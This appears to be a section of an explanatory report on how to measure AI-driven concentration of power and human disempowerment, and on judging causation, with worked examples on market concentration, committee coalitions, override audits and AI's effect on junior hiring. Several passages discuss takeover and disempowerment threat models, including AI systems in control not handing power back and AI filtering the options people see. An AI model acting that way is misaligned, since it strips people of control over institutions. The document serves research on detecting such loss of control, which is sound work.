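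AI could concentrate power in a few companies that come to dominate their customers, competitors and regulators. It could also concentrate power in a ruler who no longer needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in general could lose influence to AI systems. Each of these changes has to be measured separately, because any one can happen without the others. If ten competing firms all let AI set prices, choose staff and plan investments, a competition regulator would see a healthy market, even though people made few of these decisions.

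### Why power is harder to study than jobs or skills

Economists can compare hundreds of occupations, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and there are fewer than 200 countries. Suppose three of six similar countries automate their civil service, and ten years later all three have weaker parliaments than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three countries from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20, even though it is the clearest result the comparison could give. Surveying more citizens in each country would not help, because there would still be only six countries to compare.

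An unexposed comparison group may not exist, because a country that kept AI out of its government would still buy software from the same few companies and compete with states that had automated their armies.

The effects could also take a long time to appear. A company might need years to turn profits into political influence, and several more to change a law with it. By then it may be too late to act. Blood lead fell once refiners took lead out of gasoline, but people may not regain lost power so easily. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organization RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly.

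Finally, those who gain power may control the data needed to detect it, as the lead industry once did. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, but its *AI Chip Owners* project relies on company disclosures and on what analysts choose to publish. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed the electrical capacity of its computing over several years. Governments can withhold data too, for example by no longer publishing statistics about courts they have weakened.

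### Market shares and computing power

Concentration among companies is the easiest form to measure, because competition regulators have done it for decades. Their usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. For a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American regulators generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 points. In a highly concentrated market,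 regulators presume that any merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power.

Computing power is worth tracking because companies need it to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

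Owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, partly from companies that compete with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers used in December 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
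| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

If these five developers were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that recommend videos and advertisements. The result therefore depends heavily on which market an analyst chooses:

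| Market | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|
| AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | At least 6,900 |
| Computing used by the five developers alone | About 2,200 |
| Ownership of all AI computing | At least 1,150 |
| Use of all AI computing | At least 325 |

The first figure comes from squaring Nvidia's share of chip sales, which Stead and Hobbs put at 83%, to get 6,889. The third assumes that the four owners other than Google were equal in size, which gives the lowest possible score. The last counts only the five developers and assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide. An analyst could use these figures to call AI either a near-monopoly or a fairly open market, so a surveillance system should report concentration at several levels of the industry and keep the definitions of those levels fixed.

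The trend in a concentration score may matter more than its current value. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% share, and their computing power grows 33% faster than the world's each year. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Limits on chip production or funding could slow that growth, so the illustration is not a forecast.

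ProMarket (2024) describes market concentration as an indicator of *potential* harm to competition, so a high index does not show that a company has used its position to harm anyone. The index also treats companies as independent, although Anthropic rents computing from Google, which could in principle refuse to renew the contract. It does not measure political influence or how easily customers could leave. A hospital that could change its AI supplier in a week is less dependent than one that would need three years, even if both suppliers have the same market share. Regulators could ask large customers each year how long switching would take.

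### An index of power between pairs of actors

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, is meant to cover influence that market shares don't measure. It builds on political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a ministry had a 30% chance of weakening a safety rule anyway, and a company's lobbying raises that to 50%, the effect of the lobbying is 20 percentage points. An observer who sees only that the ministry weakened the rule cannot tell how much power the company had, because that depends on how likely the ministry was to do so without the lobbying.

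For each pair of actors, A and B, the index would describe A's resources, how A can use them, which parts of B's behavior A can affect, and by how much. It would also record what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply. The index would start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each group can influence the other three, so there are 12 relationships and, with six dimensions each, 72 assessments. Replacing "the technology sector" with ten individual companies would raise the number of relationships to 156.

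No published series of results exists yet. The designers recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers after each round. Anonymity should help because an activist may hesitate to contradict a technology executive in person.

The designers warn that different kinds of power may not be comparable, so any single total depends on how they are weighted. Suppose that a government's resources for dealing with AI companies rise from 50 to 70 on some scale, while its legal means fall from 60 to 45. With equal weights, its power rises from 55 to 57.5. If legal means count three times as much as resources, its power falls from 57.5 to about 51. Publishing the components separately avoids this problem. Some inequality is desirable, since governments, for example, should have more power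 than companies to make laws.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to function. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence could weaken.

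Power can become concentrated even if no AI system seeks it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster competitor, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Changes in one area can then reinforce changes in another, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and that people might grow richer for some time while it happened. Household income and economic growth would then be poor warning signs.

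*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress and neglect how technology is embedded in society. Courts, unions, professional bodies and voters might slow or redirect automation long before people lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the danger as real but cautions that dependence on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose every realistic means of regaining influence. Detecting disempowerment therefore means checking separately whether AI has replaced people in a role, whether the institution then needs them less, and whether it responds to them less as a result.

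Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators. The economic indicators include AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural indicator is the share of popular content created by people. The political indicators are the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts and policymaking, and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, was set up to collect such indicators.

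Most of these measure exposure, or how much AI does, rather than whether people have lost control of it. Some also have other causes, since laws can grow longer without AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point. Patterson could compare modern blood lead with preindustrial levels, but no society is known to be fully responsive to its people, so none can serve as zero on a scale of disempowerment.

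### Counting coalitions

Decision rules offer a more precise starting point. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

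In a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, which gives ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions is all human. Six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
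| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first seat alone removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, so human control can fall much faster than the human share of seats.

The table doesn't show how the AI systems vote. If both AI seats run the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person to agree with them, while people who oppose them must be unanimous. If each of the three people were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the AI systems would be on the winning side

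1 − (½)³ ≈ 88%

of the time. A single member voting independently in an otherwise identical committee would be on the winning side about 69% of the time.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose collective control. Institutions can remove people from decisions or add AI systems to the groups that decide, and AI systems can determine which options people see. Counting the seats held by people doesn't detect the third. If an AI system reduces 200 proposals to three and a committee of five people votes on those three, all ten possible three-person majorities are still human. The committee would have to examine a sample of the 197 rejected proposals to find out whether it would have preferred one of them.

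The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This alone doesn't show that power is concentrated, because a committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, containing all its members. An analyst also has to look at the coalition's size and composition. The end state is alarming whether the coalition is one AI system or one president.

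In most organizations, the formal rules are a poor guide to who decides. Under those rules, a loan officer who has full authority but accepts every AI recommendation still counts as a human decision-maker. Boudreaux suggests also monitoring how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might change human decision-making.

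### Can people still say no?

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures alone cannot separate uses of AI that increase people's power from those that reduce it. Even if every programmer in a company uses AI to write all of their code, it argues, they are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense. Boudreaux says that AI has let him build apps and simulations he never thought he could make. A minister who delegates routine paperwork to AI may have more time for decisions that matter.

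This objection is correct about adoption figures, but researchers can measure control more directly by testing whether people can refuse AI, override it and reverse the decision to use it, and whether results still follow people's preferences.

A right to refuse an automated decision means little if it is too hard to use. If a benefits office offers a human decision but takes nine months to provide one, few claimants will ask for it. An agency could send trained testers to request human decisions and record how many get one, how long it takes and what it costs them.

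Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so they override it in 8% of cases. A few years later, the override rate has fallen to 1.6%. The system may have improved until it makes errors in only 2% of cases, with reviewers as careful as before. Or it may still be wrong in 10% of cases, while reviewers now catch only 16% of the errors. Reviewers would miss 40 errors in every 10,000 decisions under the first explanation and 840 under the second.

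Planted errors can distinguish these explanations. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers cases they should flag and counting how many they approve. Careful reviewers would catch about 80 of 100 planted errors, and careless ones about 16. One reader replied that this test focuses on expected kinds of failure and ignores institutional incentives. A reviewer may notice a mistake but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organization may take months to act on the warning. The test should therefore continue until someone corrects the decision.

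An organization that can reject a single AI decision may still be unable to manage without AI, so the ability to reverse its reliance on AI is separate. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether organizations could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep enough expertise and institutional knowledge.

A city could test whether its decisions follow residents' preferences by asking them to rank possible projects before officials consult an AI system, then comparing the rankings with what the council approves. If residents ranked the projects after talking to the same system, their agreement with the council might only mean that the system had persuaded both.

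User satisfaction is an unreliable substitute for incident reports. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt values that were not their own, or act against their own values. It did not count deference or lost skills alone as disempowering. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation still controls where to go. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

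In a separate sample of conversations on which users had submitted feedback, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, partly because the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. They saw only single conversations and usually could not observe what users did afterward. The study concerns individuals, so it cannot show whether people are losing collective influence over institutions. Two of the researchers worked for Anthropic, and outside researchers could not repeat the analysis without the company's data.

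### Oil wealth and democracy

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about states with the example of *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Writers on AI fear that taxes on automated companies could have the same effect. Political scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether oil revenue has this effect. Their dispute is the nearest precedent for an ecological study of AI and political power.

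Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after adjusting for other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. But comparing countries can mislead, because oil producers may differ from other countries in other ways that affect democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that authoritarian rule might help to cause oil dependence, because countries with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries. Lasting differences in history or culture could also affect both. Studies with data starting around 1970 could do little to rule out either possibility, because many countries had already been exporting oil for decades.

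Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its resource income changed, which removes the effect of differences between countries that stay constant over time. In a 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy. In the longer published analysis, they again found no general tendency toward authoritarian rule.

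Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's own analysis does show a negative relationship between oil and democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments nationalized much of the oil industry. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the income, so rulers benefited less from their countries' oil. Averaging over two centuries could hide such a change. If oil lowered a country's democracy score by 10 points from 1976 to 2006 and had no effect from 1800 to 1975, the average effect, with every year weighted equally, would be only about 1.5 points.

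Haber and Menaldo showed that differences between countries are weak evidence, even when many studies find them. Andersen and Ross showed that a long time series also misleads if the meaning of the exposure variable changes partway through. Both points apply to AI, so researchers should measure the income that reaches a government and how much that government still depends on its citizens, not just the amount of AI in the country.

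The analogy between AI income and oil income has several weaknesses. Many of the oil studies are about whether authoritarian countries become democratic, while much of the income from AI currently goes to companies in the United States, an established democracy. Evidence that oil helps dictators survive does not show that new wealth destroys a working democracy. Most other countries would buy AI services rather than sell them, so they would resemble oil importers. The income may also strengthen companies against governments, especially if a company can threaten to move its operations abroad.

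In another respect, the analogy may understate the danger. Oil states use their revenue to pay soldiers, police officers and clerks, but they still need these people, who can refuse an order. AI might eventually do their work. No oil state has been able to replace them in this way, so even complete data on oil states would not show what happens when a government can.

Researchers also need a baseline for democracy. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, using data from the Varieties of Democracy project, counts 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and 19 that were becoming more democratic. The share of people living in democracies fell from 52% in 2016 to 28% in 2024. Most of this period came before ChatGPT, so a further decline would not by itself suggest that AI was responsible. The share can also change by 17 percentage points when a single country of 1.4 billion people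 changes category.

### Case studies, synthetic controls and audits

Because there are so few countries and companies, researchers can learn more from case studies that trace the steps between AI use and lost influence. In a ministry that automates benefit decisions, for example, they could ask who chose the rules, who could change them, and what happened when officials disagreed with the system. If the ministry came to depend less on its staff but elected politicians kept firm control, researchers could identify the step at which AI use stopped leading to lost influence. Researchers should choose the ministries before they know the results, because otherwise they will probably choose ones that had scandals.

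A *synthetic control* estimates what would have happened to a single country by combining several others. Suppose that country X lets AI decide most benefit claims from 2027, and that the share of rejected claimants who win on appeal was 30% there in 2025 and 32% in 2026. It was 20% and 22% in country A, and 40% and 42% in country B. The average of A and B matches X in both years, so it can serve as the comparison. If in 2029 the figures are 24% in A, 42% in B and 25% in X, the estimated effect is

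25 − (24 + 42) ÷ 2 = −8 percentage points.

A real study would match more years and more characteristics. To judge whether an eight-point gap is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for countries that did not automate, as if they had. With nine such countries, the strongest possible result is that X has the largest gap of the ten countries, which would happen by chance one time in ten. The method also fails if the comparison countries adopt the same systems, so researchers need to collect data before every government has adopted them. They would still have to interpret the result, since fewer successful appeals could mean either that claimants had lost influence or that the first decisions had become more accurate.

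*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that once researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly, studies over time might detect it before its worst effects. Annual audits of delegated decisions could supply the data. An independent auditor could draw a random sample of an organization's decisions and record who proposed the options, who could have stopped the decision, how long that person spent on it, and whether anyone changed the outcome. From a sample of 400, the auditor could estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of decisions that a person had meaningfully reviewed.

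The auditor would need a legal right to the records and should choose the sample, since an organization that chose its own could leave out decisions nobody had checked. The rate at which staff override the AI should not become a target, because they could meet it by changing trivial details. The auditor could plant errors and, on a few unannounced days each year, ask the organization to work without AI. An office that completes 90% of its decisions on such a day in 2027 and 30% in 2030 has lost much of its ability to do the work itself, even if its AI system has never made a serious mistake.

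## Judging causation and deciding when to act

Researchers who have measured an exposure, followed people over time and compared places still have to judge whether the exposure caused the outcome. Governments have to decide what to do, usually before the researchers agree. Austin Bradford Hill, Richard Doll's partner in the smoking studies, discussed both problems in a January 1965 lecture on occupational medicine.

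Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, proposed nine viewpoints for examining an association before concluding that it is causal. He warned that none of them could settle the question and none was indispensable, but textbooks turned them into a checklist. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that many epidemiologists still recite this list as if it were a law of nature.

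Hill declined to define causation, but he wrote that the decisive question for prevention was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, interprets this as a counterfactual comparison, which is now the standard way to define an effect in epidemiology. He argues that seven of Hill's nine viewpoints (all except strength and experiment) also depend on a theory of how the wider system works, so they become less useful as the system becomes more complex.

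### Nine viewpoints on junior hiring

The evidence is unusually rich for the claim that AI has reduced hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. As of December 2026, it fares as follows:

| Viewpoint | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Unmet |
| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods find it in different places? | Unmet |
| Specificity | Does it appear only where the suspected cause should act? | Met |
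| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Met |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more of the outcome? | Met |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Met |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit the other known facts? | Unmet |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Untested |
| Analogy | Has a similar cause had a similar effect? | Met |

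**Strength.** Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Hill thought any hidden cause of so large a difference should be easy to find. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers. He believed smoking contributed to those deaths too, but conceded that diet or lack of exercise could more easily explain the smaller difference. The 19% employment shortfall among young workers is a much weaker association than the one for lung cancer. It is equivalent to a relative risk of about 1.2, which a confounder could explain away if its associations with both exposure and outcome were only about 1.8. Höfler asks whether an association is larger than plausible bias could produce. This one may not be, since adjusting for education alone halves the related gap between the most and least exposed occupations.

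**Consistency.** The decline appears in American payroll data, government records and Swedish registers. But Hill warned that repeating a method also repeats its flaws. In his example, researchers ask patients awaiting surgery about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. Ulcer patients will therefore report more crises than hernia patients every time researchers repeat the study.

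Studies of hiring may confuse the effects of AI with those of remote work, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When the researchers examined each factor separately, a large difference (two standard deviations) in either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they examined both together, the link with remote work remained, while the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

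Their data end in 2025, and they measured the junior share of hires, which can fall simply because firms hire more senior people. Brynjolfsson's team still found a link with AI in payroll data after accounting for remote work, but the Danish study found no larger decline at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Researchers mostly agree that junior hiring has fallen, but they don't agree that AI is the reason.

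**Specificity.** The decline in employment is concentrated among young workers and in jobs where AI mostly automates tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped American states by how much their residents use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. These groups of states may also differ in how common remote work is and in the kinds of firms they have.

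**Temporality.** Höfler regards this as the one indispensable condition, at least for an individual case. Tucker's (2026) US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found that hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly at ChatGPT's release, compared with older workers in the same industries. Tucker estimates that interest rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but found no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hiring. The order of events is consistent with AI causing the drop, but the speed of the drop casts doubt on that explanation. Lambert and Schindler argue that November 2022 may be too early for AI to have changed hiring, whereas firms had already reorganized around remote work.

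**Biological gradient** is Hill's name for a dose-response relationship. Among workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson's team compared employment growth in each of the four more exposed fifths of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. In order of rising exposure, the differences were +4, −1, −15 and −18 percentage points, which looks more like a step than a slope. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) give this viewpoint less weight than Hill did, because a confounder that increases with exposure will also produce a gradient. Remote work is a confounder of this kind, because it increases with exposure to AI.

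**Plausibility.** AI is a plausible cause of the fall in junior hiring because it can do many of the routine tasks that employers used to give beginners. Remote work is just as plausible a cause. People can usually explain a result once they have seen it, so Höfler stresses that a prediction made in advance is more convincing. If junior hiring had risen, economists could have cited the customer-support study in which the least experienced workers gained most from AI.

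**Coherence.** If employers wanted fewer young workers, starting pay should also fall, but Brynjolfsson's team found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and young people's starting pay, possibly because employers are slow to change pay. The Danish result is a more serious conflict, and nobody has yet explained it.

**Experiment.** Researchers have begun to run experiments on AI adoption in companies. In *Mapping AI into Production*, they told some of 515 startups how other firms had reorganized around AI, and those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others. A similar experiment could record the ages of new hires. But startups are unusual employers, and no researcher can assign AI to a whole labor market. Researchers also can't randomly assign nursing homes to for-profit owners, so *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* applies Hill's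 viewpoints to the question of when observational evidence justifies a change in policy.

Telephone automation is an analogy for AI's possible effect on entry-level jobs. By 1940, mechanical switching had taken over the work of operators, many of them young women, in more than half of the American telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) found that later cohorts of young women were employed at similar rates because other occupations grew, though existing operators fared worse. This supports the idea that a technology can eliminate many entry-level jobs without reducing the next generation's employment rate.

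Counting how many of Hill's nine viewpoints are met, five in this case, does not give a score for causation, and Kundi emphasizes that Hill never intended unmet viewpoints to rule out a cause. Hill's test was whether any other explanation is as likely or more likely. There was none for smoking and lung cancer, but remote work is a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring, and both could be true. AI has probably contributed to the decline, but its share could be anything from very little to most of it.

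### Triangulation and negative controls

*Triangulation* means comparing methods that have different weaknesses. If each of three methods has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting that AI reduces hiring, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the errors all come from the same flaw, such as ignoring remote work, the chance is still 30%. For this reason, Hill put "a good deal of weight" on similar results from quite different methods. The case against smoking rested on 29 studies that looked back at patients' histories and 7 that followed people forward.

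Methods that disagree can still narrow the answer if researchers know which way each is likely to err. Comparing occupations probably exaggerates AI's effect on junior hiring, because exposed jobs are also remote jobs. Comparing Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots with others probably understates it, because a firm may stop recruiting in anticipation of AI. So the true effect may lie between the two results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) adds a third comparison, between American firms that adopted AI and those that did not. This comparison points to an effect on junior employment, but it is weakened by the fact that firms choose whether to adopt.

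A *negative control* is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect but a confounder probably would. Höfler gives the example of bicycle helmets. If helmets work, cyclists who wear them should have fewer head injuries but no fewer broken legs. If they also break fewer legs, it is probably because careful cyclists wear helmets more often.

Hill had applied the same reasoning to about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national rates, about one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal sinus cancer would have been expected. Deaths from other cancers were as expected, and there were 67 deaths from all other causes, slightly fewer than the 72 expected. Poverty or poor general health would have increased those deaths too. Hill considered this proof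 of a grave hazard, although nobody had identified the chemical responsible.

Older workers are a negative control for the claim about hiring. Among people aged 41 to 49, employment grew about three points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. A slump affecting everyone in the most exposed occupations therefore cannot explain the 18-point gap among the young. But remote work may especially harm beginners, so older workers are a poor control for that explanation. The few remote jobs with little exposure to AI, such as family therapy, would be a better control. If junior hiring fell as much in those jobs as in heavily exposed ones, remote work would be the more likely cause.

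The claim holds up less well against another negative control, the years before ChatGPT. The employment gap swung by 13 points early in the pandemic, which generative AI cannot have caused, so other forces can move the gap by more than half of the later decline.

### Mobile phones and brain tumors

Lead, tobacco and air pollution all turned out to be harmful, so they are a biased sample of past alarms. Mobile phones are a counterexample. They emit radio waves next to the head, billions of people adopted them within two decades, and brain tumors can take many years to develop.

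The main evidence for harm came from case-control studies. In 2010 the Interphone study, carried out in 13 countries, reported that the tenth of users with the most hours of calls had 1.4 times the odds of glioma, a common type of brain cancer. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic". But Interphone had also reported that regular users as a whole had 19% lower odds of glioma than other people. Phones are unlikely to prevent cancer, so this result suggested bias. For example, controls who used phones may have been more willing to take part than those who didn't, and patients may have misremembered how much they called.

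Cohort studies avoided relying on patients to remember their past phone use. *Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours* (Frei, Poulsen and colleagues, 2011) followed 358,403 Danish phone subscribers through national registers. Among men who had subscribed for at least 13 years, the rate of brain and nervous system tumors was 1.03 times the rate among non-subscribers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers could not identify people whose employers paid for their phones and counted them as non-subscribers, which could have hidden a small effect. *Cellular Telephone Use and the Risk of Brain Tumors* (Schüz, Pirie and colleagues, 2022) instead asked 776,156 British women about their own use. Over 14 years, women who had ever used a mobile phone had 0.97 times the brain tumor rate of those who had not.

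National cancer records provided a check with different weaknesses. *Mobile phone use and glioma risk* (Little, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2012) showed that American glioma rates stayed roughly constant between 1992 and 2008, while phone use grew from rare to almost universal. If the risks one Swedish research group reported had been correct, the 2008 rate would have been at least 40% higher than it was.

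Trends can rule out only fairly large effects. If 90% of people use phones and use raises their risk by 40%, the national rate should rise by 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. If only the heaviest tenth of users have that extra risk, the national rate rises by about 4%, which is easy to miss. The American data were compatible with the modest excess risk in Interphone.

*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population*, a 2024 review by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues commissioned by the WHO, covered 63 articles on human evidence and found with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumors. In the pooled results, people who had used a mobile phone had 1.01 times the glioma risk of those who had not. A companion review of animal studies in 2025 leaves some doubt, because it found strong evidence of gliomas in male rats exposed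 to radio waves. But those animals typically received whole-body doses over much of their lives, and three kinds of evidence from humans agree. The worry was reasonable in 2011, and so was the usual advice to use a headset, which cost very little, but banning mobile phones would have been a serious mistake.

### What a mistake costs

Hill wanted scientists to judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, and officials to consider the consequences before acting. He would restrict a morning sickness drug on "relatively slight evidence" and replace a suspect industrial oil on "fair evidence", but he would need "very strong evidence" to make people give up cigarettes or a favorite household fuel.

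Phillips and Goodman consider this his most neglected lesson, although they think he dismissed the interests of pregnant women too easily. They add that keeping things as they are is also a decision. If a chemical is easy to replace and has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a government can sensibly ban it without waiting for proof. They argue that researchers and companies would have less reason to manipulate results if a small change in certainty no longer determined whether regulators acted.

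An invented example shows how to compare the two kinds of error. A government is considering two responses to the fall in junior hiring. A subsidy for employers who take on beginners would cost $1 billion over five years. A restriction on using AI for junior tasks would cost $8 billion, mostly in lost benefits from AI. If AI is responsible for the fall, it will do $12 billion of harm over that period. The subsidy would prevent $6 billion of that harm, and the restriction would prevent $10 billion.

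| Total loss ($ billions) | AI is responsible | AI is not responsible | Expected loss at 40% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Subsidy | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Restriction | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 | 8.8 |

An action is better than waiting if

probability that the claim is true × harm prevented > cost of the action.

The subsidy passes this test if the probability is above 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%, and the restriction only if it is above 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. Evidence that justifies one policy can therefore be far too weak to justify another.

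These figures depend on whether the effects can be reversed. Ministers can end a subsidy after a year, but graduates who miss a first job may never catch up. If lasting career damage doubled both the harm and the amount each policy prevented, the subsidy would be worthwhile above about 8%, and above 40% the restriction would be better than waiting. But a restriction that permanently drove away useful AI services would cost more than $8 billion.

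### Acting early or waiting

The case for acting early is stronger when harm accumulates or is hard to undo, as it was with lead. Waiting can also weaken the evidence, because fewer unexposed people remain for comparison and baseline data become outdated. Companies and workers come to depend on a technology over time, so a restriction that would cause little disruption in the technology's second year may cause a great deal in its tenth.

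Waiting for stronger evidence can be reasonable because acting early has risks. AI has large benefits, and delaying them harms people, such as patients whose cancers a doctor would have found with its help. Policymakers may also target the wrong cause. If remote work explains most of the decline in junior hiring, restricting AI would leave graduates no better off, whereas teaching managers to train beginners remotely might help. AI also changes so quickly that a rule based on evidence about the chatbots of 2024 may not suit the agents of 2027. Phillips and Goodman criticize precautionary rules that forbid anything not yet proved safe, because people who follow them decide by default instead of using what they already know, as Robert Kehoe did when he demanded proof of harm from leaded gasoline.

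The evidence on junior hiring is strong enough to justify better measurement and trials of hiring subsidies, which could help young people even if AI turned out not to be the cause, but not broad limits on AI at work. Weaker evidence could be enough for other harms. For example, a hospital gives up little by scheduling regular sessions without AI to keep its doctors in practice, so weaker evidence that their skills are fading would justify doing so.

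### Who holds the evidence

In the same example, if a study showed in time whether AI was responsible, the government would pay for the subsidy only if it was. The expected loss would fall from $3.4 billion to 0.4 × $7 billion = $2.8 billion, so the study would be worth up to $600 million. Funding alone would not make the study possible, however, because private companies hold much of the data.

Parikh and colleagues contrast AI with medicines and pollution, for which governments require reports that independent researchers can use. AI companies' usage records remain proprietary, and other companies hold essential data too, such as ADP's payroll records.

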